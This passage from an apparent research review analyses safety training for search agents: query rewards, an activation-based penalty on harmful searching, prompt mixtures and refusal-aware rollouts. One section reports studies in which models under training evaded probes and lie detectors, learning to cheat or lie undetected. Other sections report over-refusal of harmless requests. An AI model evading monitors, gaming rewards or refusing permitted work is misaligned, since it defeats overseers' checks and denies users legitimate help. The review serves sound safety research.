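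| | full SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The agent with the query reward is safer on all three sets in both versions. In the earlier version, its safe answers are also more helpful, scoring 2.76 against 2.59 on RRB and 2.62 against 2.36 on StrongREJECT. Still, the final-answer reward accounts for most of the drop in the harmful rate on RRB. Utility-only training leaves that rate at 32.4%, and the final-answer reward alone brings it down to 8.9% in the latest version. Adding the query reward lowers it by another 6.7 points.

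The table also gives reason for caution, because the harmful rate on WildTeaming without the query reward is 23.8% in one version and 3.6% in the other. This 20-point difference is far larger than the effect of the query reward in either version (8.2 and 1.7 points). Something else, perhaps a changed setting or chance differences in training, can evidently affect this agent more. The study's standard deviations don't show whether chance differences in training explain the gap. They seem to reflect repeated testing rather than repeated training, since Zhan and colleagues also report them for untrained models.

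The query reward's effect reverses when SafeSearch gives every safe answer a flat score of 4. In the earlier version, adding the query reward to that agent raises the harmful rate from 4.8% to 5.8% on RRB, from 2.7% to 6.3% on StrongREJECT and from 5.9% to 10.1% on WildTeaming. The agent's safe answers become slightly more helpful. Whether a query reward makes an agent safer therefore depends on how the final-answer reward treats refusals.

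The query reward is too small to explain this reversal. On WildTeaming, the rise in harmful answers lowers the average final-answer score from about 3.68 to 3.44, while three safe queries add at most 0.027. At least on prompts like these, the agent would have earned a higher total reward by behaving like the one trained without the query reward.

The same calculation for the agents with the helpfulness score gives the opposite result. The full SafeSearch agent has an average final-answer score of 1.96 on WildTeaming, compared with 1.54 for the agent without the query reward, so it would be the better agent even if the query reward didn't count. The query reward doesn't noticeably change which behaviour earns the most in either case. If it caused these differences, it must have done so by changing what the agent learned during training, for example through the credit each query received. The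 differences could also come mostly from chance.

### The effect on how often the agent searches

Zhan and colleagues argue that the query reward teaches the agent to search safely, and that safe searches lead to richer answers. Their example is a request for the most effective methods of discrimination. The agent trained without the query reward searches for "common methods of discrimination" and gives a harmful answer. The full SafeSearch agent declines, searches for effective ways to combat discrimination, and suggests education and policy changes.

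The search rates support this account only in part. They come from the earlier version and show how often each 7-billion-parameter agent made at least one search:

| Reward for a safe answer | Query reward | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (utility-only) | no | 72.8% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Helpfulness score, 1 to 4 | no | 41.9% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
| Helpfulness score, 1 to 4 | yes | 21.8% | 4.9% | 8.5% |
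| Flat 4 | no | 15.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Flat 4 | yes | 31.9% | 19.9% | 12.5% |

With the flat score, the query reward raises the search rate on StrongREJECT from 1.4% to 19.9%, which fits the claim that it encourages searching. With the helpfulness score, which the full method uses, it cuts the rate from 27.9% to 4.9%. The full agent might still search safely on more prompts than the agent trained without the query reward. But even if all of the full agent's searches were safe, that would be true only if the other agent searched safely on fewer than 18% of the prompts where it searched (4.9/27.9).

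The full agent gives more helpful answers while searching less, so the improvement is also hard to credit to searching. A better description is that the query reward discourages searching on harmful requests, and the agent learns to offer useful alternatives from memory.

The 78% threshold could explain why the effect changes direction. The helpfulness score encourages the agent to attempt useful answers to harmful requests, so its queries may often be unsafe, in which case the query reward discourages searching. With the flat score, the agent mostly refuses. If its few queries are nearly always safe, each one earns a small bonus, and the agent learns to search more. Comparing the share of unsafe queries in the two agents trained without the query reward would test this explanation.

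Fewer searches may also explain much of the gain in safety. On StrongREJECT, the four agents trained with a safety reward rank in the same order by search rate as by harmful rate. The agent that searches least, on 1.4% of prompts, gives harmful answers to 2.7%, and the agent that searches most, on 27.9%, gives harmful answers to 9.5%. The rankings also match on RRB and WildTeaming, except that the two middle agents swap places. Four agents are too few to show that searching causes the harm, but this is the pattern one would expect if the query reward worked mainly by changing how often the agent searches.

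Step-by-step rewards have unpredictable effects on how often agents search in ordinary training too. One method in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* rewards each search according to how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.99 searches per question in one of the two tool formats tested, compared with 1.72 under the plain outcome reward. The Qwen2.5-7B base model averaged 1.00 search, compared with 1.99 under the outcome reward, and its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 29.7%.

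### Varying the weight

Zhan and colleagues also trained agents with weights other than 0.01 and averaged the results over the datasets. Every agent with a positive weight had a lower harmful rate and more helpful safe answers than the agent with a weight of zero. They conclude that the exact weight matters little for safety. Accuracy on trivia varied more as the weight increased, so a large weight could make the agent less reliable at its main task.

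This makes it less likely that the benefit comes from one lucky training run with a weight of 0.01. But all the comparisons use the same zero-weight agent, so if that agent happened to be unusually harmful, every positive weight would look beneficial. This is a real possibility because the zero-weight agent's WildTeaming rate changed a lot between versions. The simplest way to check would be to train several zero-weight agents.

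Wei and colleagues' results give another reason to keep the weight small. They split each rollout into turns and trained on each turn independently. The resulting agents often earned high rewards for individual turns but answered fewer questions correctly, with an average exact match of 0.28 to 0.34. A search agent with a heavily weighted query reward could similarly learn to write queries that the judge scores highly without giving better answers.

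### Blocking queries or filtering documents

A simpler option is to leave the utility-only agent as it is and put a filter around it. Blocking unsafe queries, as described earlier, made the 7-billion-parameter agent only slightly safer. Zhan and colleagues also tried a filter that lets the search run but removes unsafe documents from the results, and they tested both filters on the smaller agent. Neither filter helped much:

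| Agent | Method | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | no filter | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| | unsafe queries blocked | 50.5% | 55.3% | 88.8% |
| | unsafe documents removed | 49.5% | 62.1% | 88.0% |
| 7B | no filter | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| | unsafe queries blocked | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% |
| | unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% |

The largest improvement is 8.2 points, for blocking queries in the smaller agent on StrongREJECT. Even there, more than half of the answers remain harmful.

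The filters don't change the agent's tendency to comply with harmful requests, so it can still answer from memory after a blocked search or write a harmful answer using only harmless documents. Wikipedia probably contains few detailed instructions for crimes, so removing unsafe documents may change little. A document filter might help more on the open web, where such instructions are easier to find.

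Zhan and colleagues support the query reward with their conclusion that controlling queries works better than controlling documents. This holds on all three sets for the 7-billion-parameter agent, but only on StrongREJECT for the smaller agent. On the other two sets, removing documents gives the smaller agent slightly lower rates.

Blocking had weak results, but a query reward could be more effective. A filter acts on an agent that has finished training, whereas a reward changes the model's weights and can affect its answers as well as its searches. But every agent that Zhan and colleagues trained with the query reward also had a safety reward for the final answer, so their experiments can't show whether rewarding safe queries would be enough to make an agent refuse harmful requests.

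## Penalising an internal sign of harmful searching

A query judge can only act once the agent has written a query. Yang and colleagues instead check the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model just before the query begins, and lower the reward if they point towards harmful searching. Their training needs no judge and no harmful prompts. When made to search before they can refuse, the resulting agents write queries about as safe as the starting model's, which are mostly unsafe in this test.

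### How the penalty works

Yang and colleagues compute the harmful-search direction once, from the starting model, and keep it fixed. They use the directions that steered queries best, which are the trigger direction at layer 14 for Qwen2.5-7B and the request direction at layer 20 for Llama-3.2-3B. Each training step then has five parts:

1. The agent answers a batch of trivia questions, and each rollout earns its task reward.
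2. The program cuts each rollout at the marker that opens a search and runs the text up to that point through the frozen copy.
3. It takes the copy's activation at the marker, scales it to length 1 and projects it on the direction.
4. It sets negative projections to zero, multiplies positive ones by a weight of 16 and subtracts the result from the task reward.
5. GRPO updates the agent with the new rewards.

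In symbols, with h for the activation and d for the direction (both of length 1), the reward is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\max(0,\;h\cdot d),\qquad \lambda=16$$

Positive projections averaged about 0.04 on trivia, which costs a rollout 16 × 0.04 = 0.64. With the task rewards that Yang and colleagues use for search training, this gives:

| Rollout on a trivia question | Task reward | Projection | Final reward |
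|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a search | 1.0 | negative | 1.00 |
| Correct, with a search | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Correct, without a search | 0.8 | none | 0.80 |
| Wrong, reference answer in the results | 0.3 | negative | 0.30 |
| Wrong, reference answer in the results | 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

At a weight of 16, a correct answer with a typical penalty still earns slightly more than a wrong answer without one. Yang and colleagues also tried weights of 8 and 32, and chose 16 for its balance of safety and accuracy. At 32, the penalised correct answer would earn −0.28, less than any unpenalised wrong answer. The weight only matters when the task rewards in a group differ. If all five rollouts are correct and only one has a positive projection, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −2.0 at any weight.

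As the third row shows, an agent that answers from memory has no search marker to measure, so it earns more than one that searches and gets a typical penalty. The fixed search penalty in *SAAS* led an agent to skip searches it needed, and a penalty on the marker could do the same on questions the agent can sometimes answer from memory.

The measurement is also taken before the query begins, so the frozen copy processes the question and the agent's reasoning but not the query itself. Two rollouts with identical reasoning therefore get the same penalty, even if only one goes on to search for something harmful. The penalty can still change queries indirectly, because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout.

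The unexplained sign of the direction is a problem here too. Adding these directions made queries safer, so if the sign is the same in both experiments, penalising positive projections should push the agent away from safe queries. The agents didn't become less safe, so the two experiments probably use opposite signs.

### Results for Qwen and Llama

Yang and colleagues trained one agent from each model for 200 steps of GRPO, using trivia alone. They then tested the agents on harmful requests with the trigger that makes them search first:

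| Measure (0–100) | Qwen, starting model | Llama, starting model | Qwen, with the penalty | Llama, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search safety | 37.0 | 22.5 | 39.7 | 24.8 |
| Answer safety | 74.8 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 |
| Refusal | 75.3 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 74.8 |

Search safety ends up 2 to 3 points above the starting model's, too small a difference to count as an improvement. Agents trained without the penalty, apparently with PPO, scored 22.7 to 29.4 for Qwen and 12.6 to 13.5 for Llama when made to search first. Yang and colleagues plot the scores of GRPO agents trained without the penalty but don't tabulate them, so the penalty's exact benefit under GRPO is uncertain. They report that GRPO did more damage than PPO, which would make the benefit larger than the PPO scores suggest.

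They describe all three measures as restored, but this is less clear for refusal. Llama's refusal score is 4.4 points below the starting model's and close to the 74.0 of the agent without the penalty. Qwen's score of 74.0 is also within the 71.8 to 76.7 range of its agents without the penalty. The penalty seems to help mainly with what the agents search for and how much harmful content they produce, which makes sense because the direction was chosen to control queries.

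On the judge's original scale from 1 to 5, Llama's score of 24.8 corresponds to an average of about 2, which the scoring instructions define as a very harmful query. The penalty prevents most of the additional damage from search training, but it doesn't make an agent safe when the agent has to search first.

Yang and colleagues report that the penalty causes little loss of accuracy on trivia and adds 0.3% to the GPU computation per step. The increase is small because the frozen copy processes a short piece of text once, while the agent has to generate every word of its rollouts.

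However, each result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues argue that the damage from search training is unlikely to be chance, because it appears across 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search setup. That argument doesn't cover the penalty, which they tested on two models with one algorithm. They also evaluated the penalty with the same kind of trigger they used to find the problem, and they leave open whether it would withstand attacks designed to get around it.

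The penalised runs also use a KL penalty weight of 0.01 and batches of 32 questions, compared with 0.001 and 512 in the main GRPO runs. The stronger KL penalty could preserve some safety even without the penalty based on the direction.

### Why trivia questions are enough

The penalty can work without harmful prompts because some searches on harmless questions also fall on the harmful side of the direction. This happened for 9.7% of training queries with Qwen and 13.6% with Llama, so the agent still gets practice in moving away from that side.

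These percentages are averages over all of training, and the penalty acts mostly at the start. For Qwen, about 65% of projections were positive in the first 25 steps, so most of its trivia searches initially fell on the harmful side. By step 50, fewer than 1% of queries were penalised. If searches were spread evenly over the 200 steps, the first 25 steps would contribute 0.65 × 25/200, or about 8 of the 9.7 percentage points.

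Yang and colleagues interpret the rapid fall as a sign that the agent has internalised the safety signal. Their agents' queries on harmful requests partly support this, since they often begin with phrases such as "consequences of" or "ethical implications of". But those phrases would be useless in a search for who won an election, so the agent must have lowered the projection on trivia questions in some other way. Since the frozen copy never changes, the agent can only have done this by changing the text before the search marker. A small change in how it words its reasoning might be enough. It isn't clear why this should lead to safer queries on harmful requests.

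Once nearly all projections are negative, the penalty provides little further training signal. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a similar internal reward to train a model that writes tasks, points out that a measurement can separate examples well and still be almost useless in training if it gives every new sample nearly the same score. This may be harmless for Yang and colleagues' agents, because the penalty would become active again if searches drifted back to the harmful side.

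### Harmful training prompts and a random direction

Yang and colleagues tried two other mixtures of training data with Qwen. In the first, they added 8,000 harmful examples to the trivia. These examples earned no task reward, so only the projection affected their score. The agent trained on this mixture did about as well as the one trained on trivia alone.

The penalty changed at the same time, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of harmful data. Negative projections were no longer set to zero, so a search on the safe side earned a bonus. With a projection of −0.04, the bonus would be 0.64. Harmful examples might have helped more, or less, with the original penalty.

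In the second variant, the training data contained 32,000 harmful examples and no trivia. The agent either stopped searching or wrote the placeholder word "query" as its search, because nothing in this reward favoured useful searches. SafeSearch avoids this problem by keeping trivia in its training data.

They also replaced the harmful-search direction with a random one, which did not improve search safety, and they conclude that the benefit depends on the specific direction. However, the random direction gave a negative projection for all 30,016 training queries, so the penalty was always zero. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of penalising an unrelated direction.

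Their explanation that harmless queries fall on the negative side of any random direction can't be right, because reversing a direction makes every negative projection positive. The activations at the search marker probably share a large component, which puts them all on the same side of many directions. A better control would use a random direction shifted so that the penalty applies as often as in the real experiment.

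If Yang and colleagues ran the failed control with the same settings as the penalised agent, it also shows that the stronger KL penalty and smaller batches did not preserve search safety by themselves. The benefit for Qwen would then come from having an active penalty, even if the experiment can't show that only this direction would work.

### Compared with a query judge

The internal penalty takes less compute than the query judge in SafeSearch, a 20-billion-parameter model that must generate a label for every query on a harmful request. It also removes the need for harmful prompts during reinforcement learning, but they are still needed to compute the directions. Yang and colleagues used 600 harmful instructions for this, and a developer would need to repeat the computation for each new starting model.

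The internal penalty is also much larger. A typical positive projection lowers the reward by 0.64, about 37 times the 0.0175 that a SafeSearch agent loses for an unsafe first query under PPO. A correct trivia answer earns 1 under both methods, so the internal penalty can cancel a good part of the task reward.

Each method can miss cases that the other might catch. SafeSearch's judge can miss an innocent-looking search that serves a harmful request, because it never receives the request. The frozen copy processes the request but not the query. In one published rollout, Yang and colleagues' search-trained Qwen agent refuses to help hack a bank's website, offers to explain how banks can test and improve their sites, and then searches for common hacking techniques. The text before the search sounds safe, so the penalty could easily miss this search, while a judge could catch it from the query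 alone.

No study has compared the two methods on the same agents. Yang and colleagues report scores for penalised agents only when the agents have to search first. A developer could combine the methods, since they measure different parts of the rollout.

### Whether an agent can learn to avoid the penalty

An agent could learn to keep its projection negative and still search for harmful material. Yang and colleagues did not test for this directly, but researchers studying other behaviours have trained models against similar internal measurements. Many of these studies use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a behaviour from a model's activations.

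A model can get past such a measurement by writing text that the probe misjudges or by changing its activations. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed both when they penalised a small model for cheating on coding tasks. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already misjudged, and later shifted its activations as well. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to come with larger activation shifts.

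When the measurement uses a frozen copy of the model, an agent gains nothing by shifting its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* notes that the reward then depends only on the text. The agent can still write text that the measurement misjudges. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B using a lie detector and rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Some models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers and evaded the detector, even though it used the original model's activations.

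Other models in the same study became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. The effect of the KL penalty is mildly encouraging for Yang and colleagues' method, which uses ten times the KL weight of their main runs. Their direction's accuracy on new queries is harder to judge, because they report how well it steers queries but not how many harmful searches it detects.

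Penalising a simple linear measurement can sometimes work. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, a reward penalty based on a linear probe fitted before training held cheating on coding tasks near zero for 720 steps in three separate runs. But when they replaced the probe with the difference between two averages, the method Yang and colleagues use, the reward collapsed and they stopped the run early. When they put the penalty directly into the training loss instead of the reward, known examples of cheating no longer set off the original alarms by step 720.

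*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner that supports the same conclusion. Standard linear probes were vulnerable to evasion, while probes that combine information from many tokens resisted it. Yang and colleagues use a linear measurement at a single token, which takes little compute but may be easier to evade.

The closest precedent for rewarding a model using probes on a frozen copy is Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), *Features as Rewards*, who trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. They found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, but say it might with more training. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large model with web search. False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer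 of them initially. The rest came from the model correcting its claims as it wrote, with the probes also choosing the best of 32 attempts. The corrections also had to be readable and on topic, which limits how far a model can distort its text to raise its probe scores.

Search agents trained on trivia have less incentive to evade the probe than the models in the cheating and lying experiments, where the unwanted behaviour earned a reward whenever the probe missed it. A harmful query earns no reward on a trivia question, so the agent gains nothing by hiding one. The greater risk is that the agent learns to word its reasoning in a way that avoids the penalty from the frozen copy on trivia but has little effect on its harmful searches.

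Yang and colleagues' safety scores partly address this risk because a separate judge rated the queries themselves. If the agents had only learned to avoid the measurement, their search safety should have stayed as low as it was without the penalty, but it was higher. This check covers only one run per model, after 200 steps, with the agents forced to search.

A developer who trained for longer could also update the measurement. *Search-G1* (2026) uses internal measurements to reward agents for searching only when they need to, and recalibrates the measurements periodically during training. Doing the same for harmful searching would require new examples of harmful and harmless queries, so the method would lose part of its advantage in cost and data.

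## Choosing prompts and rollouts from which refusal can be learned

Yang and colleagues' internal penalty works with trivia questions alone, but a reward for safe answers needs harmful requests and rollouts that differ in safety. With GRPO, the agent learns nothing about safety from a group of rollouts that are all safe or all unsafe, and such groups become common as its behaviour becomes more consistent. Researchers have proposed several remedies but developed most of them for models without search training.

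### Mixing harmful requests into search training

SafeSearch combines the two kinds of prompt from the start. Zhan and colleagues shuffle 79,168 trivia questions with 12,204 requests from WildTeaming's training set, so harmful requests make up about 13% of the total. Shi and colleagues used a similar share of unanswerable problems, 10%, to preserve refusals in mathematics.

The alternative is to finish search training and then train for safety. Zhan and colleagues avoid this because of the safety tax, the loss of other abilities that can follow safety training. They cite Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, who described it in 2025 for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. An update that makes the agent worse at searching lowers the reward on most prompts in a mixture, but doesn't lower it in a separate safety stage, which contains no trivia questions.

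Estimates of how much safety training reduces reasoning ability vary widely. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B after supervised training on STAR-1, a set of safe reasoning examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 60.0% to 46.0%. For the same model and training set, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller fall, from 74.2% to 72.5%, and a rise in the model's average over four reasoning tests. When *Self-ReSET* instead used reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the AIME score stayed at 60.0%.

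That result is encouraging for mixed training, but the experiment changed the algorithm as well as the data. Zhan and colleagues didn't train a search agent in two stages for comparison, so we don't know how much accuracy their mixture saves.

### Legitimate requests that sound harmful

Trivia questions help an agent keep its search skills, but they do little to prevent over-refusal. If the training data contains only trivia and plainly harmful requests, an agent can earn a high reward by refusing everything that mentions weapons, drugs or hacking. It might then refuse a journalist who asks how police trace stolen guns. Adding legitimate requests that sound harmful discourages this, because the agent loses reward when it refuses them.

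RUBAS has few requests of this kind. Loye and colleagues train on 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and 118 harmless ones. GPT-5.1 wrote the harmful and sensitive tasks around a chosen type of risk, and the harmless tasks around ordinary tools and no risk. They include the harmless tasks partly to reduce over-refusal, but these probably don't resemble harmful tasks. The sensitive tasks come closer, since they are legitimate but carry a risk. None of the main benchmarks for RUBAS measures over-refusal directly, so it is hard to know whether this mixture reduces it enough.

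SafeSearch has no separate group of such requests either. This may be one reason its agent refuses more OR-Bench prompts than the untrained agent does.

Including legitimate requests that models tend to refuse doesn't always prevent over-refusal. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two reasoning models on a mixture with equal numbers of these requests and harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's helpfulness score on XSTest, another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, fell from 90.4 to 78.0. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose slightly, from 96.0 to 96.8. Zhang and colleagues also found that DAPO made the same Llama model more cautious, but not a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The right mixture may therefore depend on the starting model.

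| Study | Harmful prompts | Other prompts | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 12,204 | 79,168 trivia questions | 13% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 legitimate requests that models tend to refuse, 3,000 mathematics problems | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,500 harmless requests | 50% |
| Loye and colleagues | 2,000 | 235 sensitive tasks, 118 harmless tasks | 85% |

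### When a group of rollouts gives no signal

GRPO learns from a group only when its rewards differ. Suppose a rollout on some harmful request is safe with probability p, and the reward depends only on safety. The probability that all G rollouts in a group earn the same reward is

$$p^{G}+(1-p)^{G}$$

The first term is the probability that all rollouts in a group are safe, and the second is the probability that all are unsafe. With p = 0.98 and G = 5, the first term is 0.904 and the second is almost zero, so every advantage is zero in about 90% of groups.

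| Probability that a rollout is safe | Silent groups, G = 5 | Silent groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 90% | 85% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 59% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 1% |

Increasing the group size helps, but slowly. If each rollout is safe with probability p = 0.98, a group needs 35 rollouts to have a better than even chance of including an unsafe one.

Chen and colleagues proved this result for safety training in October 2026, giving the probability of a mixed group as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. They point out that the lack of a training signal matters less when all the rollouts in a group are safe, because the model already behaves well on that prompt. When all of them are unsafe, the model needs to change, but GRPO provides no signal for changing it. In their training runs with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, about half of the groups of eight rollouts were entirely unsafe.

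DAPO deals with silent groups by discarding them. This avoids wasted updates, but it also drops the requests that the model always answers unsafely.

Chen and colleagues describe a further problem for training that includes an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. In a silent group, only this bonus and the KL penalty still affect the update. If the model can reach only unsafe responses, the best probabilities for them are

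$$\pi^{*}(y\mid q)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_{H}}$$

where q is the prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the reference model, and λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. If the two weights are equal, α is 0.5, and two unsafe responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.75 and 0.25. The model is as unsafe as before, but in more varied ways. Search-R1's objective has no entropy bonus, so α is 1 and this effect disappears.

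Silent groups should be common early in SafeSearch training. The untrained 7-billion-parameter agent gives unsafe answers to 83.9% of WildTeaming test prompts. If every prompt had this rate, about 42% of groups of five would be silent, nearly all because all five answers were unsafe. The real share is probably higher because the rate varies between prompts, and prompts that almost always or almost never get an unsafe answer produce the most silent groups.

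In SafeSearch, safe answers can earn different rewards depending on how helpful they are, but the rewards for unsafe answers can differ only through the small query reward and the format penalty. The reward is therefore least informative when the agent's answers are unsafe, which is when it most needs to improve.

SafeSearch still works with GRPO. Zhan and colleagues' GRPO agent reached harmful rates of 1.0% on RRB, 0.5% on StrongREJECT and 0.6% on WildTeaming, far below those of the GRPO agent trained without the safety reward. Groups whose rollouts all received the same reward may have slowed training, but they didn't stop it. One plausible reason is that refusals learned on easier requests carried over to harder ones, whose groups then contained both refusals and harmful answers.

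### Supplying a safe example

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, pairs every harmful prompt with a safe reference response. The model learns to imitate this response, including its reasoning, alongside the usual GRPO update. It therefore has a safe example to learn from even when all its own rollouts are unsafe.

Beacon also filters the rollouts. It pairs the rollout with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps in advantage for training. This concentrates the update on rollouts that clearly differ in advantage, but it can't create a difference in a group whose rollouts all received the same reward.

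The remaining parts of Beacon address over-refusal. On a harmful prompt, the reward is a safety score. On a harmless one, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A needless refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.5 for honesty would receive a reward of 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would get from the safety score alone. An additional KL penalty, applied only on harmless prompts, keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original model's without restricting its refusals of harmful ones.

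The table compares Beacon with plain GRPO and with ThinkSafe, a supervised method whose safe responses Beacon uses as references. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, from the same project as WildTeaming, contains disguised harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
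| Qwen3-8B | Harmful, HarmBench | 35.1 | 27.7 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| | Harmful, WildJailbreak | 38.4 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| | Over-refusal, XSTest | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Harmful, HarmBench | 52.3 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 20.9 |
| | Harmful, WildJailbreak | 49.7 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 3.1 |
| | Over-refusal, XSTest | 0.4 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

On Qwen3-8B, imitating safe responses achieves most of the improvement without any reinforcement learning. On the DeepSeek model, plain GRPO is slightly safer than Beacon on HarmBench, but it refuses a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts. Beacon's main advantage there is that it makes the model safer without making it refuse so many harmless prompts.

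Chen and colleagues also tested three general methods that restore non-zero advantages without adding safe examples. None improved on plain GRPO's average error for Qwen3-8B. This supports the view that a model stuck on unsafe answers needs a safe example and not just a stronger signal.

Chen and colleagues' test of Beacon's individual parts is harder to trust. One variant has an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, so its average over the four safety benchmarks should be at least 3.6%, but they report 2.36%. They may have averaged different benchmarks in different rows, so the test isn't reliable evidence of how much each part contributes.

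### Refusal as an action that ends the rollout

A refusal-aware rollout is a procedure that lets an agent refuse, recognises the refusal and rewards it. Search-R1's procedure doesn't do this, because it responds to a plain refusal by telling the model to rethink. SafeSearch rewards refusals, but it doesn't stop the agent from searching first.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a method that makes refusal a separate action. The agent plans each step and can add an explicit safety check. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a refusal tool with a reason. The refusal tool ends the rollout immediately, so the agent can't refuse and then continue the task.

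A refusal tool and safety instructions can reduce harm even without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave both to GPT-4o and GPT-5, harm scores on AgentHarm fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5. Both models also refused more harmless tasks, with rates rising from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

MOSAIC trains on comparisons between rollouts instead of absolute safety scores. It samples four rollouts per task, and GPT-4o compares the rollouts in all six pairs. A rollout earns 1 for each win, 0.5 for each tie and 0 for each loss, so its score lies between 0 and 3. Separate terms reward correct formatting and penalise long turns.

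Agarwal and colleagues publish one group in full. The user asks for a summary of recent research on sound frequencies in therapy, and the tools include one for reading files. The last column gives the GRPO advantage from the comparison scores alone:

| Rollout | Result against the others | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | beats B and C, loses to D | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| B: answers from general knowledge | loses to A, ties with C and D | 1.0 | −0.63 |
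| C: lists common frequency ranges | loses to A and D, ties with B | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| D: reads a research file and answers from it | beats A and C, ties with B | 2.5 | +1.26 |

If a judge had labelled all four rollouts appropriate, the group would have provided no learning signal. The comparisons usefully put the rollout that consulted the evidence at the top. But they also give the refusal a positive advantage, even though the request is harmless. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is too cautious.

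Comparisons also can't show whether a whole group is acceptable. The four scores always add up to 6, whether the rollouts are all safe or all harmful. In a harmful group, the least harmful rollout can get a positive advantage. Training then makes a harmful response more likely, even as it moves the model in a better direction. If the judge finds all four equally good or bad, every score is 1.5 and the group again provides no training signal. Ties rose from about half of the comparisons to about three-quarters during training.

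MOSAIC's effect on Qwen2.5-7B varies considerably between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training six times with the same settings:

| AgentHarm measure | Untrained | Main run | Mean of six repeats | Range of six repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score (0–1) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Refusal of harmful tasks | 74% | 87% | 84% | 75–94% |
| Refusal of harmless tasks | 13% | 15% | 17% | 8–31% |

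The run with the lowest harm score, 0.03, also refused the largest share of harmless tasks, 31%. A developer who trained only once could get either a very cautious agent or one that refuses harmful tasks hardly more often than before training. Few of the safety studies of search agents repeat their training, so similar variation could explain some of the smaller differences they report.

The repeated runs also weaken the evidence for having the judge compare rollouts. When the judge labeled each rollout separately, the harm score was 0.14 and the refusal rate was 79%, both within the range of the six runs. Comparing rollouts more clearly reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results, from 44% to 33%. The evidence for the explicit safety check is stronger, because removing it from training lowered the refusal rate on harmful tasks to 59%, well below the rate in every repeated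 run.

Training doesn't always make a model safer. After MOSAIC training, Microsoft's Phi-4 refused 88% of harmful tasks, down from 94%, and 19% of harmless ones, down from 43%. That is a reasonable trade for a model that refuses too much, but it would be a poor one for a search agent that already refuses less than it used to.

### Learning to recover from flawed reasoning

Another approach deliberately starts some rollouts with flawed reasoning. To show why this might help, Peng and colleagues made four larger models continue from the first 200 words of a small, unsafe model's reasoning. The larger models' average safety score on StrongREJECT fell from 58 to 37 out of 100.

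Their training method, RECAP, first released in October 2025, teaches a model to recover from such openings. Half of the harmful prompts come with up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model, and some harmless prompts come with overly cautious reasoning. The model continues from there and is rewarded only for its final answer, so it has to reject the flawed reasoning to score well. The training update excludes the inserted text, much as search training excludes retrieved passages.

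RECAP could also reduce the number of silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same safety reward, although Peng and colleagues don't present it this way. If a model answers safely 98% of the time, but only 60% after an unsafe opening, adding that opening cuts the share of silent groups from 90% to 9% with five rollouts per group. RECAP helps less when the model is already nearly always unsafe, because an unsafe opening makes safe rollouts even rarer.

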